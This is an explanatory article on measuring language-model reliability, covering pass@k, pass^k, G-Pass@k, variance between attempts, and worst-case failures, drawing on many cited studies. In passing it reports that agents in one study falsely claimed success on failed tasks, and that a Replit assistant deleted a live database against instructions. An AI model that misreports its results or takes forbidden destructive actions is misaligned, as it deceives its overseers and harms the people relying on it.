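# Reporting hallucination rates and worst-case failures alongside pass@k

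## What an average score leaves out

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a question or instruction. Developers test one on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers, and publish the share it got right. For programming and similar work, they often also publish pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries at a task succeeds. Both figures measure success but leave out how often the model states something false, how often it fails at a task it managed an hour earlier, and how much damage its worst mistakes do. Hallucination rates and measures of worst-case failure supply that information.

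### Why one question gets several answers

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. Each step depends on the tokens already chosen, so a small early difference can lead to a different answer.

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens. Even at temperature 0, when it always picks the most likely token, the output varies between runs because rounding errors and the way servers group requests shift the probabilities slightly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six coding agents ten times each, at two temperature settings, on 500 software-repair tasks. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command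 line.) One agent at temperature 0 solved 18.2% of the tasks in its worst run and 21.4% in its best. Across all settings, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as large as many of the improvements developers announce.

An *attempt*, also called a trial, run, sample or rollout, is one complete output sampled from a model for one question or task. The *per-question success probability*, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given question is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as the share of several attempts that are correct.

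An average score holds only for the exact wording of the problems tested. In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite coding and cybersecurity problems about 30 times each, with a new backstory and new terms, and made 50 attempts at every version. Experts removed the versions that had become easier or harder. Success rates still differed between versions by far more than chance would explain. In a related test, some plain versions of a coding problem had higher success rates than other versions with added hints.

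A benchmark score also depends on the *checker* that decides whether each attempt is correct, which may be a set of software tests, a proof checker, a person, or another model. "Correct" therefore means "accepted by the checker", and checkers sometimes reject good attempts and accept bad ones. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing after it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Accepting bad attempts may be the more common error. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-examined 84 passes that agents had earned on a benchmark of long professional tasks. They re-ran the grading, traced where the answers came from, compared the agents' closing claims with what had happened, and repeated the runs. Only 19 of the 84 survived all four checks.

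Failed attempts also differ. An *abstention* is a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A plain accuracy score gives zero to both, even though only the hallucination misleads the user. Similarly, Sediqin and colleagues point out that an agent that fails and claims success gets the same score as one that admits failure. They confirmed false claims of success from every model they tested.

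### Variation between questions and between attempts

Suppose a model makes four attempts at each of three questions, with these invented results:

| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | correct | correct | correct | correct | 4 of 4 |
| Question B | correct | false | false | correct | 2 of 4 |
| Question C | abstains | false | abstains | abstains | 0 of 4 |

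Six of the twelve attempts are correct, so the average score is 50%. The last column varies because some questions are harder for this model than others. The results within row B vary even though the question is the same.

Now imagine a second model that gets every one of the three questions right on exactly two attempts out of four. It also scores 50%, but for this model no question is harder than another, and all the variation lies between attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources with a standard identity, the law of total variance. For answers marked right or wrong it reads:

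total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

If we treat the observed shares as the true values of p, which is crude with only four attempts, the total variance is 0.167 + 0.083 = 0.25 for the model in the table and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for the second model. The two models have the same average and the same total variance, and differ only in how that variance splits between the two terms. An evaluator who makes one attempt per question cannot compute the split, because every question then looks either solved or failed.

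*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two benchmarks with similar average scores but different patterns of results. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small data tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each individual question, but their results varied more from question to question.

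How much of the variation comes from each source depends on the benchmark and the settings. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repeating the runs reduces only the variation between attempts. They calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error around a score by just 14% for the median model and 23% at most. The rest of the uncertainty comes from having only 99 problems.

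Wang finds that averaging over repeated attempts can make results much more precise. This appears to contradict the previous finding, but the two are compatible because Wang compares pairs of models on the same questions, so much of the difficulty is common to both and cancels out of the difference. Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, whereas Wang finds that variation between attempts tends to dominate at 0.7 to 1.

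NIST distinguishes between using a score to describe accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and using it to estimate accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to the second figure, which is the one most readers want. It does so even when a model never changes its answers.

### Average, best and worst performance

The table above gives three scores. Average performance, or pass@1, is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is 50% here. Best achievable performance, or pass@k (here with k = 4), counts a question as solved if any attempt succeeded. Two of the three questions qualify, so the score is 67%. Worst performance, or pass^k, counts a question only if every attempt succeeded. One question qualifies, so the score is 33%. The second model, which is right on half its attempts at every question, has the same average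 of 50%, but a best score of 100% and a worst score of 0%.

Such gaps are common in practice. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A stronger agent solved 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. Newer agents also give inconsistent results. For the five agent set-ups that Sediqin and colleagues tested in 2026, between 18% and 46% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail over five identical runs.

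Faulty tools can also make an agent much less reliable while barely affecting its best performance. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made agents' tools fail at random, in up to 60% of calls. The share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share they completed all three times fell sharply. The first figure alone would suggest that faulty tools did little harm. A peak score can hide inconsistency too. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both reached 0.80 in their best run, but Qwen's results varied so much that its peak was not reproducible.

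All three scores depend only on whether each attempt was correct. If the three false answers in the table were replaced with abstentions, the average, best and worst scores would not change. The scores also don't reflect how severe a failure is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure.

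### Why sampling cannot establish the worst case

"Worst" has so far meant the worst of a few attempts at a few questions. Strictly, the worst case is the most harmful output a model could produce for any input, which no test can establish by sampling.

Testing can't establish a model's worst-case failure, because no test set contains every question, let alone every wording of every question, and wording changes the result. A hostile user would also search for the inputs that an ordinary test set lacks.

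Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, a model has some chance, however tiny, of producing any possible text. The strict worst case is then the most harmful thing anyone could write, which is much the same for nearly every model and therefore useless for comparing them. Models differ in how likely they are to produce bad outputs, but this is hard to estimate from a small sample. If a model fails badly once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no bad failure. A test without failures only limits how common they can be, and only on inputs like the ones tested.

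Engineers in older industries set a target frequency for disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Evaluators of language models do something similar on a much smaller scale. They measure how often a model succeeds on every one of several attempts, or how often a specified kind of failure occurs. They also use *tail measures*, which describe only the worst outcomes, such as the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

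Under NIST's draft guidance, high-stakes assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which quotes this line, asks NIST to recommend that evaluators report worst observed outcomes and the spread of severity alongside averages. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good average.

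### Which measure fits which use

An international network of government evaluators advises in NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that evaluators settle the purpose of a test before anything else, since the upper limit of what a model can do and its typical performance in use call for different tests. For the measures here, the purpose mostly comes down to who sees the output, whether anyone or anything catches errors before someone acts on it, and what an uncaught error costs. As a rough sum:

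expected cost of errors per use = chance of an error × chance that nothing catches it × cost of an uncaught error

When a reliable checker tests a model's answers before they reach the user, wrong answers do almost no harm. A programmer with a good test suite can generate ten solutions, discard nine and lose only computing time. Best achievable performance is the right measure for such work, and Dalal and colleagues defend pass@k there because people can readily test each solution.

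A human reviewer catches most errors, but not all. Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review for the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable. Average performance matters more when someone reviews the output, because every bad attempt takes up the reviewer's time. If an assistant gets 10% of 10,000 requests wrong, a reviewer who catches 95% of those 1,000 errors lets 50 through. Without the reviewer, all 1,000 reach customers, even though the model and its score haven't changed. For unreviewed work like this, a measure of whether the model succeeds on every attempt is much closer to what the company needs than an average score.

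The last term can outweigh the other two. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A company exposed to that kind of loss needs to know how often such failures happen and how bad they get, and it can't learn either from a success rate, even a very high one.

A person who reads the output may not catch its errors. In another incident, a New York City government chatbot gave business owners illegal advice. People usually ask a chatbot a legal question because they do not know the law, which makes it hard for them to notice a false answer. An evaluator of such a system should check how often it states falsehoods, and whether it abstains when it can't answer reliably, before measuring how many questions it can answer.

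## Computing pass@k and deciding when it applies

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, in which a model writes a small program from a description. Researchers once scored these programs mainly by comparing their text with a reference solution. This works badly because two programs can look quite different and do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that wrong programs often matched the reference text more closely than correct ones did. They argued for running the programs instead. They took pass@k from a 2019 study by Kulal and colleagues, which scored programs with unit tests, small automatic checks of what a program does.

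The 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on public code, and the paper's method of calculating pass@k became the usual one. They wrote 164 problems by hand, called HumanEval, and drew 200 attempts at each. The largest Codex model scored 28.8% at pass@1, 46.8% at pass@10 and 72.3% at pass@100.

### Counting the draws without a success

To measure pass@5, an evaluator could make five attempts at every question and record whether any succeeded. The result is right on average but noisy, because each question contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts per question, usually many more than k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from those n include at least one success.

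Write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k attempts that one can choose from n. Since n − c attempts failed, C(n − c, k) of those sets contain nothing but failures. The share of sets with at least one success is therefore:

pass@k for one question = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a question and two are correct, so n = 10 and c = 2. For k = 1, there are ten choices, eight of which are failures, so pass@1 is 1 − 8/10 = 20%. For k = 5, there are 252 sets of five attempts, 56 of which contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 ≈ 77.8%.

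Drawing the attempts one at a time gives the same answer. The chance of drawing five failures in a row without replacement is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 22.2%. Software should use this product because the values of C(n, k) become very large when n is 200. If there are fewer than k failures, every possible set includes a success, so the pass@k estimate is 100%.

The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all questions, so pass@k has to be computed for each question before averaging. In the invented table in the previous section, a model attempted three questions four times each and got four, two and zero attempts right. Its pass@2 is 100% on the first question, 83.3% on the second and 0% on the third, for an average of 61.1%. Pooling all twelve attempts (n = 12, c = 6) would instead give 77.3%, because extra successes on an easy question would offset failures on a hard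 one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one batch of n attempts per question is enough to estimate pass@k for every k up to n. The same 200 attempts can therefore give pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. The estimates get noisier as k approaches n, and at k = n there is only one possible set of attempts, so each question's estimate is either 0 or 1. In *AMIR-GRPO*, for example, Yari and Koto (2026) make eight attempts per question and stop at k = 4.

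### Why the obvious shortcut is too low

If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the true pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With two successes in ten attempts, substituting the observed share c/n for p gives a pass@5 of 67.2%, whereas the unbiased estimate is 77.8%.

A single example can't show which figure is better because p is unknown, so we need a case where p is known. If p is 50% and the model makes two attempts, the true pass@2 is 75%.

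| Correct attempts | How often this happens | Counting formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 2 of 2 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Average | | 75% | 62.5% |

The counting formula may be too high or too low in any one case, but it is right on average. The shortcut is too low on average because it effectively puts each attempt back before drawing the next, so it can count the same failure twice as if it were a new try. The counting formula never draws the same attempt twice. Any particular set of k attempts fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, and the formula averages over all such sets, so its average is exact.

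The shortcut's error also shrinks as n grows. With four attempts instead of two, its estimate for the same model would average 68.75%. An evaluator could raise a model's score just by sampling more, and Chen and colleagues found that the gap did not fully close even when n was more than five times k. This matters because published evaluations use very different values of n. *PythonSaga* (2024) cites one that made 200 attempts per problem with open models and 20 with models it reached through a paid interface. Under the counting formula, the smaller sample makes the result noisier but does not bias it.

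### How fast pass@k rises

In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026) uses dice to show how little a high pass@k can mean. Suppose success means rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die, which happens 5% of the time. Pass@25 is then 72% and pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" because every extra roll multiplies the chance of never rolling a 20 by 0.95.

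| Success on one attempt | pass@5 | pass@25 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 72.3% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

At k = 100 the die is almost indistinguishable from a model that succeeds four times as often.

On a real benchmark, pass@k rises more slowly with k than it would if every problem were equally hard. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving each HumanEval problem on each attempt, its pass@10 would have been about 97%, but it was 46.8%. Chen and colleagues show three of the problems, on which Codex succeeded in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. At k = 100, the first two are almost certain to count as solved, while the third has only a 39% chance. A score at large k therefore depends mostly on the problems that a model very rarely solves, and is a poor measure of its performance on the rest.

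### What pass@k measures well

Despite Brooker's title, pass@k has good uses, such as the case in the previous section, where a dependable checker picks a correct answer out of many attempts. Chen and colleagues tried several ways of choosing among 100 attempts by Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on small self-contained programs. A single attempt solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems. Choosing the attempt the model gave the highest average probability per token solved 44.5%, and choosing with the unit tests solved 77.5%. The last figure is pass@100, and a user can reach it only with a checker as good as the benchmark's unit tests.

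Weaker checkers can still come close to pass@k. Chen and colleagues also used APPS, a set of coding problems whose descriptions each include three worked examples. They generated 1,000 programs per problem and kept only those that gave the right output on the examples, which any contestant would also have had. On introductory problems, this filter raised the success rate of a single program from 4.1% to 22.8%. Pass@1000, the highest rate any method of choosing among the programs could reach, was 25.0%. On competition problems, the filter raised the success rate from 0.02% to 3.0%, and pass@1000 was 3.2%.

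Brooker accepts this use where tasks are simple, checkers are reliable and no person has to look at the failures, because the chance of success then improves exponentially while the cost grows only in proportion to k. Extra attempts help less when the checker is unreliable, since each one is another chance for a wrong answer to get through. It must also be possible to discard a failed attempt, as with a program that fails its tests. An agent that has sent an email can't take it back and try again.

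The other good use is to separate a missing ability from bad luck in sampling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that average scores can understate what a model can do, because a few failed attempts at a hard problem don't show that the model can't solve it. Yang (2026) gives an example in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. If a model solves one problem in 1% of attempts and another in 0.01%, a single attempt at either will almost certainly fail. In 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92% for the first and 2.5% for the second.

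"Can solve" has to come with a value of k, though, because with enough attempts even random text would contain the solution. Lucky guesses are a more practical worry. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest that many evaluators use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The untrained model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and for 5 of 6 on the AIME. Luck explains few of these successes, though the AIME sample is tiny. Lucky guesses are less of a concern on programming problems, since a program is very unlikely to pass a whole test suite by accident.

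### When pass@1 rises and pass@k falls

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason. During training, the model makes several attempts at each question, a program marks them, and the training procedure makes the correct attempts more likely. This raises average scores, often by a lot, and they wanted to know whether it also lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

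In one experiment they took Qwen2.5-7B, a base model that had not yet had this training, and trained it on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems with GRPO, a popular algorithm. They then tested it on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

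Success on a single attempt almost tripled, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@1 rose from 34.5% to 76.3%, while pass@256 fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.4%.

The experiment shows that a model can get much better on average while the range of problems it ever solves narrows. The range also narrowed in a separate comparison on the 2024 AIME, where the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and a trained version solved 19, all among the 23.

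The trained model is still far more useful to someone who sees only one answer. To benefit from the base model's 69.1%, a user would need 256 attempts at each problem and some way of recognising the correct one.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily narrow a model's range. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to an early checkpoint. When the same checkpoint was first trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their base versions after reinforcement learning, but its results stop at k = 16. They are weak evidence against a later reversal, since the base models in other studies typically overtake the trained ones at k = 20 or more.

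Some of the published reversals are doubtful. Yang re-tested nine publicly available trained models against their base models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four fell behind their base models at some point between k = 25 and k = 74, but three of the losses could have been chance, and the fourth was barely statistically significant. But these tests can easily miss a small loss. For one of the other models, Yang puts the chance of detecting a real loss at about 21%.

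The limit on answer length also matters. Base models tend to write longer, less focused answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts, and the checker marks those as wrong. For DeepScaleR, a small model, Yang found no reversal with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

Yang then ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training data, with 128 attempts at each and the longest limit. DeepScaleR was 7.6 points ahead of its base model at k = 1 and 2.0 points behind at k = 128. A second small model went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. Two larger models showed no clear loss. Yang also trained one small base model with GRPO in four ways. All four versions fell behind the base model at about k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. The effect that Yue and colleagues found therefore occurs in some models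 but not all, and it was fairly small in Yang's cleaner comparison.

Yang also traced the source of the losses. The second small model's base model solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Most hard problems became easier, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve, the trained model repeatedly settled on the same wrong answer. A fall in pass@k can therefore come from a small group of problems while most others improve.

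Developers have a practical reason to watch pass@k during GRPO training, which scores each attempt against the average for its group. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) explains that if all the attempts at a question fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from that question. With eight attempts per question, pass@8 is the expected share of training questions with at least one success to learn from. The paper's GRPO variant, which uses part of the worked solution as a hint during training, raised average pass@8 by 2.60% and 2.21% on two small models.

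### Misuses

The most common temptation is to quote pass@k for a product that shows its user one answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of code completion, where the programmer wants one suggestion and there are no unit tests to choose it with. Codex-S had a pass@100 of 77.5%, but a tool that showed one of its answers would have been right 37.7% of the time, or 44.5% with the best method of choosing that didn't need tests. Brooker makes the same point more bluntly, observing that people who try something ten times and see it work once don't conclude that it works.

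Comparing scores at different values of k is just as misleading, because pass@k can only stay level or rise as k grows. On HumanEval, GPT-J, an open model that Chen and colleagues tested alongside Codex, had a pass@100 of 27.7%, close to the largest Codex model's pass@1 of 28.8%. But pass@100 allows a hundred attempts per problem, and GPT-J's pass@1 was 11.6%.

Using the same k is not always enough for a fair comparison. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help only when there are many of them. A table that gives each score at its best temperature therefore describes two different set-ups of one model. Length limits can also reverse a result. On two sets of programming problems, Yang found that two trained models beat their base model at pass@1 with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but were behind it at every k up to 64 with a limit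 of 2,000.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder mistake, in which the evaluator has only one submission per task and treats its unit tests as separate attempts, so that n becomes the number of tests and c the number passed. A program that passes 4 of 10 tests then gets a "pass@5" of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%. Both programs are wrong, since a correct one must pass every test, and the second scores higher only because it has fewer tests. Tests of a single program also aren't independent attempts, because one bug can make many of them fail. The pass@1 estimate from either submission is 0%, and estimating pass@5 requires at least five attempts.

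In simulated data from three agents, this mistake produced scores of 96% to 98%, while the correct calculation gave 0% to 12.5%. Jiang and colleagues present the mistake as current practice, but the only faulty code they examine belongs to their own benchmark, so it is unclear how common the mistake is elsewhere.

The gap between passing tests and completing tasks is easier to find in real work. Jiang and colleagues gave a coding agent five real software problems, with one attempt at each. Its changes passed 80% of the hidden tests on average but solved only one problem. One failed attempt passed 644 of 646 tests, including every test of existing behavior, but failed the two that checked the repair. Five tasks from one software project are too few for a reliable rate, but they show why Chen and colleagues refused to report the percentage of tests passed.

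Jiang and colleagues call their corrected measure "reliability@k", which readers could confuse with pass^k. It is pass@k calculated correctly, so an agent that fails four times out of five can still score well on it.

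## Measuring success on every attempt

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the average chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where nobody discards the bad attempts.

The benchmark tests agents on 115 retail tasks, such as exchanging an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. A second language model plays the customer. The agent looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow a written company policy. When the conversation ends, a program checks that the database matches the one correct result and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

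Every repeat starts from the same database and the same instructions to the simulated customer, but the conversation varies because both models sample their words. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. Those results are old, but evaluators of agents still use pass^8.

### Counting the draws without a failure

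The calculation mirrors the one for pass@k, again with c successes in n attempts at a task. Of the C(n, k) possible sets of k attempts, C(c, k) contain only successes, so:

pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts contain only successes, so pass^3 is 46.7%. Pass@3 is 100%, because there are only two failures and any three attempts must include a success. For both measures, the benchmark's score is the average over tasks, and the two are equal at k = 1.

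Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, and gives 51.2% here. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, gives both formulas. The simpler formula overestimates pass^k on average. If the true success rate p is 50% and the evaluator makes two attempts, the true pass^2 is 25%, but the simpler formula averages 37.5%. The equivalent formula for pass@k is too low on average, so an evaluator who uses the simpler formulas for both measures will make the model look more consistent than it is.

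The counting formula has its own trap when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that look up information, gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten attempts. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* interprets as the chance that eight users in a row all have a good experience. But an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time would satisfy eight users in a row 16.8% of the time (0.8^8), if they all made the same request. The formula gets this right only on average:

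| Correct attempts out of 10 | How often this happens if p = 80% | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% |
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% |
| Average | | 16.8% |

Only the row for nine successes is close to the true value. The estimate becomes useful when an evaluator averages it over many tasks or makes many more than k attempts at each.

A perfect record on one task is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when every attempt succeeds, the estimated margin of error is zero, even though the true chance of success may be below 100%. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

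### Two models with the same average

A steady model and an erratic model can both have a pass@1 of 80%. The steady model solves the same 80% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. The erratic model solves each task on 80% of attempts.

| | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic model | 80% | almost 100% | 16.8% |

For a given pass@1, pass^k ranges from pass@1 raised to the power k, which the erratic model gets, up to pass@1, which the steady model gets. For GPT-4o on the retail tasks, these limits at k = 8 were 1.9% and 61%. Its actual pass^8 was about 25%, which means that it handled some tasks dependably and many others only some of the time.

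Which model is better depends on how it is deployed. The operator of the steady model can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person. Rabanser and colleagues use this argument to support measuring reliability separately from accuracy, since targeted debugging is possible only when failures recur on the same tasks. The erratic model could fail any task, but with a dependable checker and a few retries it would complete nearly all of them, while the steady model would stay at 80%.

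The two models are equally likely to succeed for a customer who brings one task once. If eight customers each bring a task picked at random, the chance that all eight tasks succeed is also the same for both models, at 16.8%. Pass^8 instead measures whether a model succeeds on all eight attempts at the same task. It matters when many people make the same request and should get the same treatment, or when an agent repeats a job on a schedule.

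Real agents fall between the extremes, and their order can depend on the measure. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks with three agents:

| Model | Tasks never solved | Sometimes solved | Always solved | pass@8 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 | 76% | 24.4% | 12.9% | 0% |
| Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 | 68% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 24% |
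| Grok | 5 | 19 | 1 | 80% | 16.4% | 6.0% | 4% |

The Grok agent solved the most tasks at least once and the Opus agent solved the fewest, but Opus was by far the most dependable. With 25 tasks, a pass^8 of 4% is one task, so the gap between Grok and Gemini at k = 8 means very little. The three columns of counts are still worth publishing, because a low pass^k can come from tasks a model can't do or from tasks it solves only some of the time, and the counts separate the two.

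*Bank-World* also states that pass^k can serve as a forecast only if new attempts are independent and run under the same set-up. Deployed agents often don't meet this condition, for instance when the developer updates the model.

Measuring success on every attempt requires more than one attempt per task. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers on agents report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

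### Requiring most attempts to succeed

All k out of k is a harsh standard for some uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, introduced G-Pass@k, which requires a set share of the k attempts to succeed. If m is the smallest number of successes that meets the requirement, the estimate for one question is:

G-Pass@k = sum over j from m to k of C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

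Each term is the chance of drawing exactly j successes. If eight of ten attempts succeed and at least two of three must succeed, 56 of the 120 sets of three contain exactly two successes and 56 contain three, so the score is 112/120, or 93.3%. This version suits a system that asks a model three times and takes the majority answer. The formula becomes pass@k when only one success is required and pass^k when all k are required.

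Liu and colleagues ran models 48 times on each problem in LiveMathBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, and calculated scores for k = 16. The models are old, but four of them show how much the requirement matters:

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | At least 8 of 16 | At least 12 of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | 41.6% | 39.4% | 37.1% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.7% | 47.3% | 39.6% | 29.0% |
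| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.1% | 83.6% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B is ten points ahead of Mistral-Large on a single answer, but slightly behind when all 16 answers must be right. QwQ is within nine points of DeepSeek R1 on a single answer, but 29 points behind when all 16 must be right.

To get a single number, Liu and colleagues average the scores for every requirement above half, which for k = 16 means 9 to 16 successes. Qwen2.5-72B averages 37.8% and Mistral-Large 36.4%, but these averages don't show that the models' ranking changes with the number of successes required, as the separate columns do. An evaluator who knows how many successes an application needs should report the score for that number.

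### How errors build up over a task

The arithmetic of repeated attempts also applies to the steps within one attempt. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability and any error ruins the result, the chance of completing the task is that probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
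| 96% | 66.5% | 44.2% | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| 98% | 81.7% | 66.8% | 36.4% | 13.3% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on single questions can fail most multi-step tasks. On the assumptions above, a model fails more than half the time once a task reaches 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or 35 steps at 98%. An agent with 98% success per step completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time, but completes it eight times in a row only 3.9% of the time.

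The assumptions are crude. A coding agent that sees an error message can fix its mistake, so it may do much better than the figures in the table. An unnoticed mistake can also cause errors in every later step, and then the errors are no longer independent. Measuring success on whole tasks is safer than calculating it from accuracy on single steps.

### Sixteen correct answers in a row

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a benchmark built around pass^k. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

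The main score, family pass^4, is stricter than its name suggests. A model earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four attempts at each of the four questions (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). DeepMind sampled six answers to every question. Under the usual counting formula, one wrong answer among a family's 24 would cut its score from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of that question's six answers avoid the error.

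The top five models scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, which credits a model for solving a family at least once. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores was between 7.6 and 80.1 percentage points.

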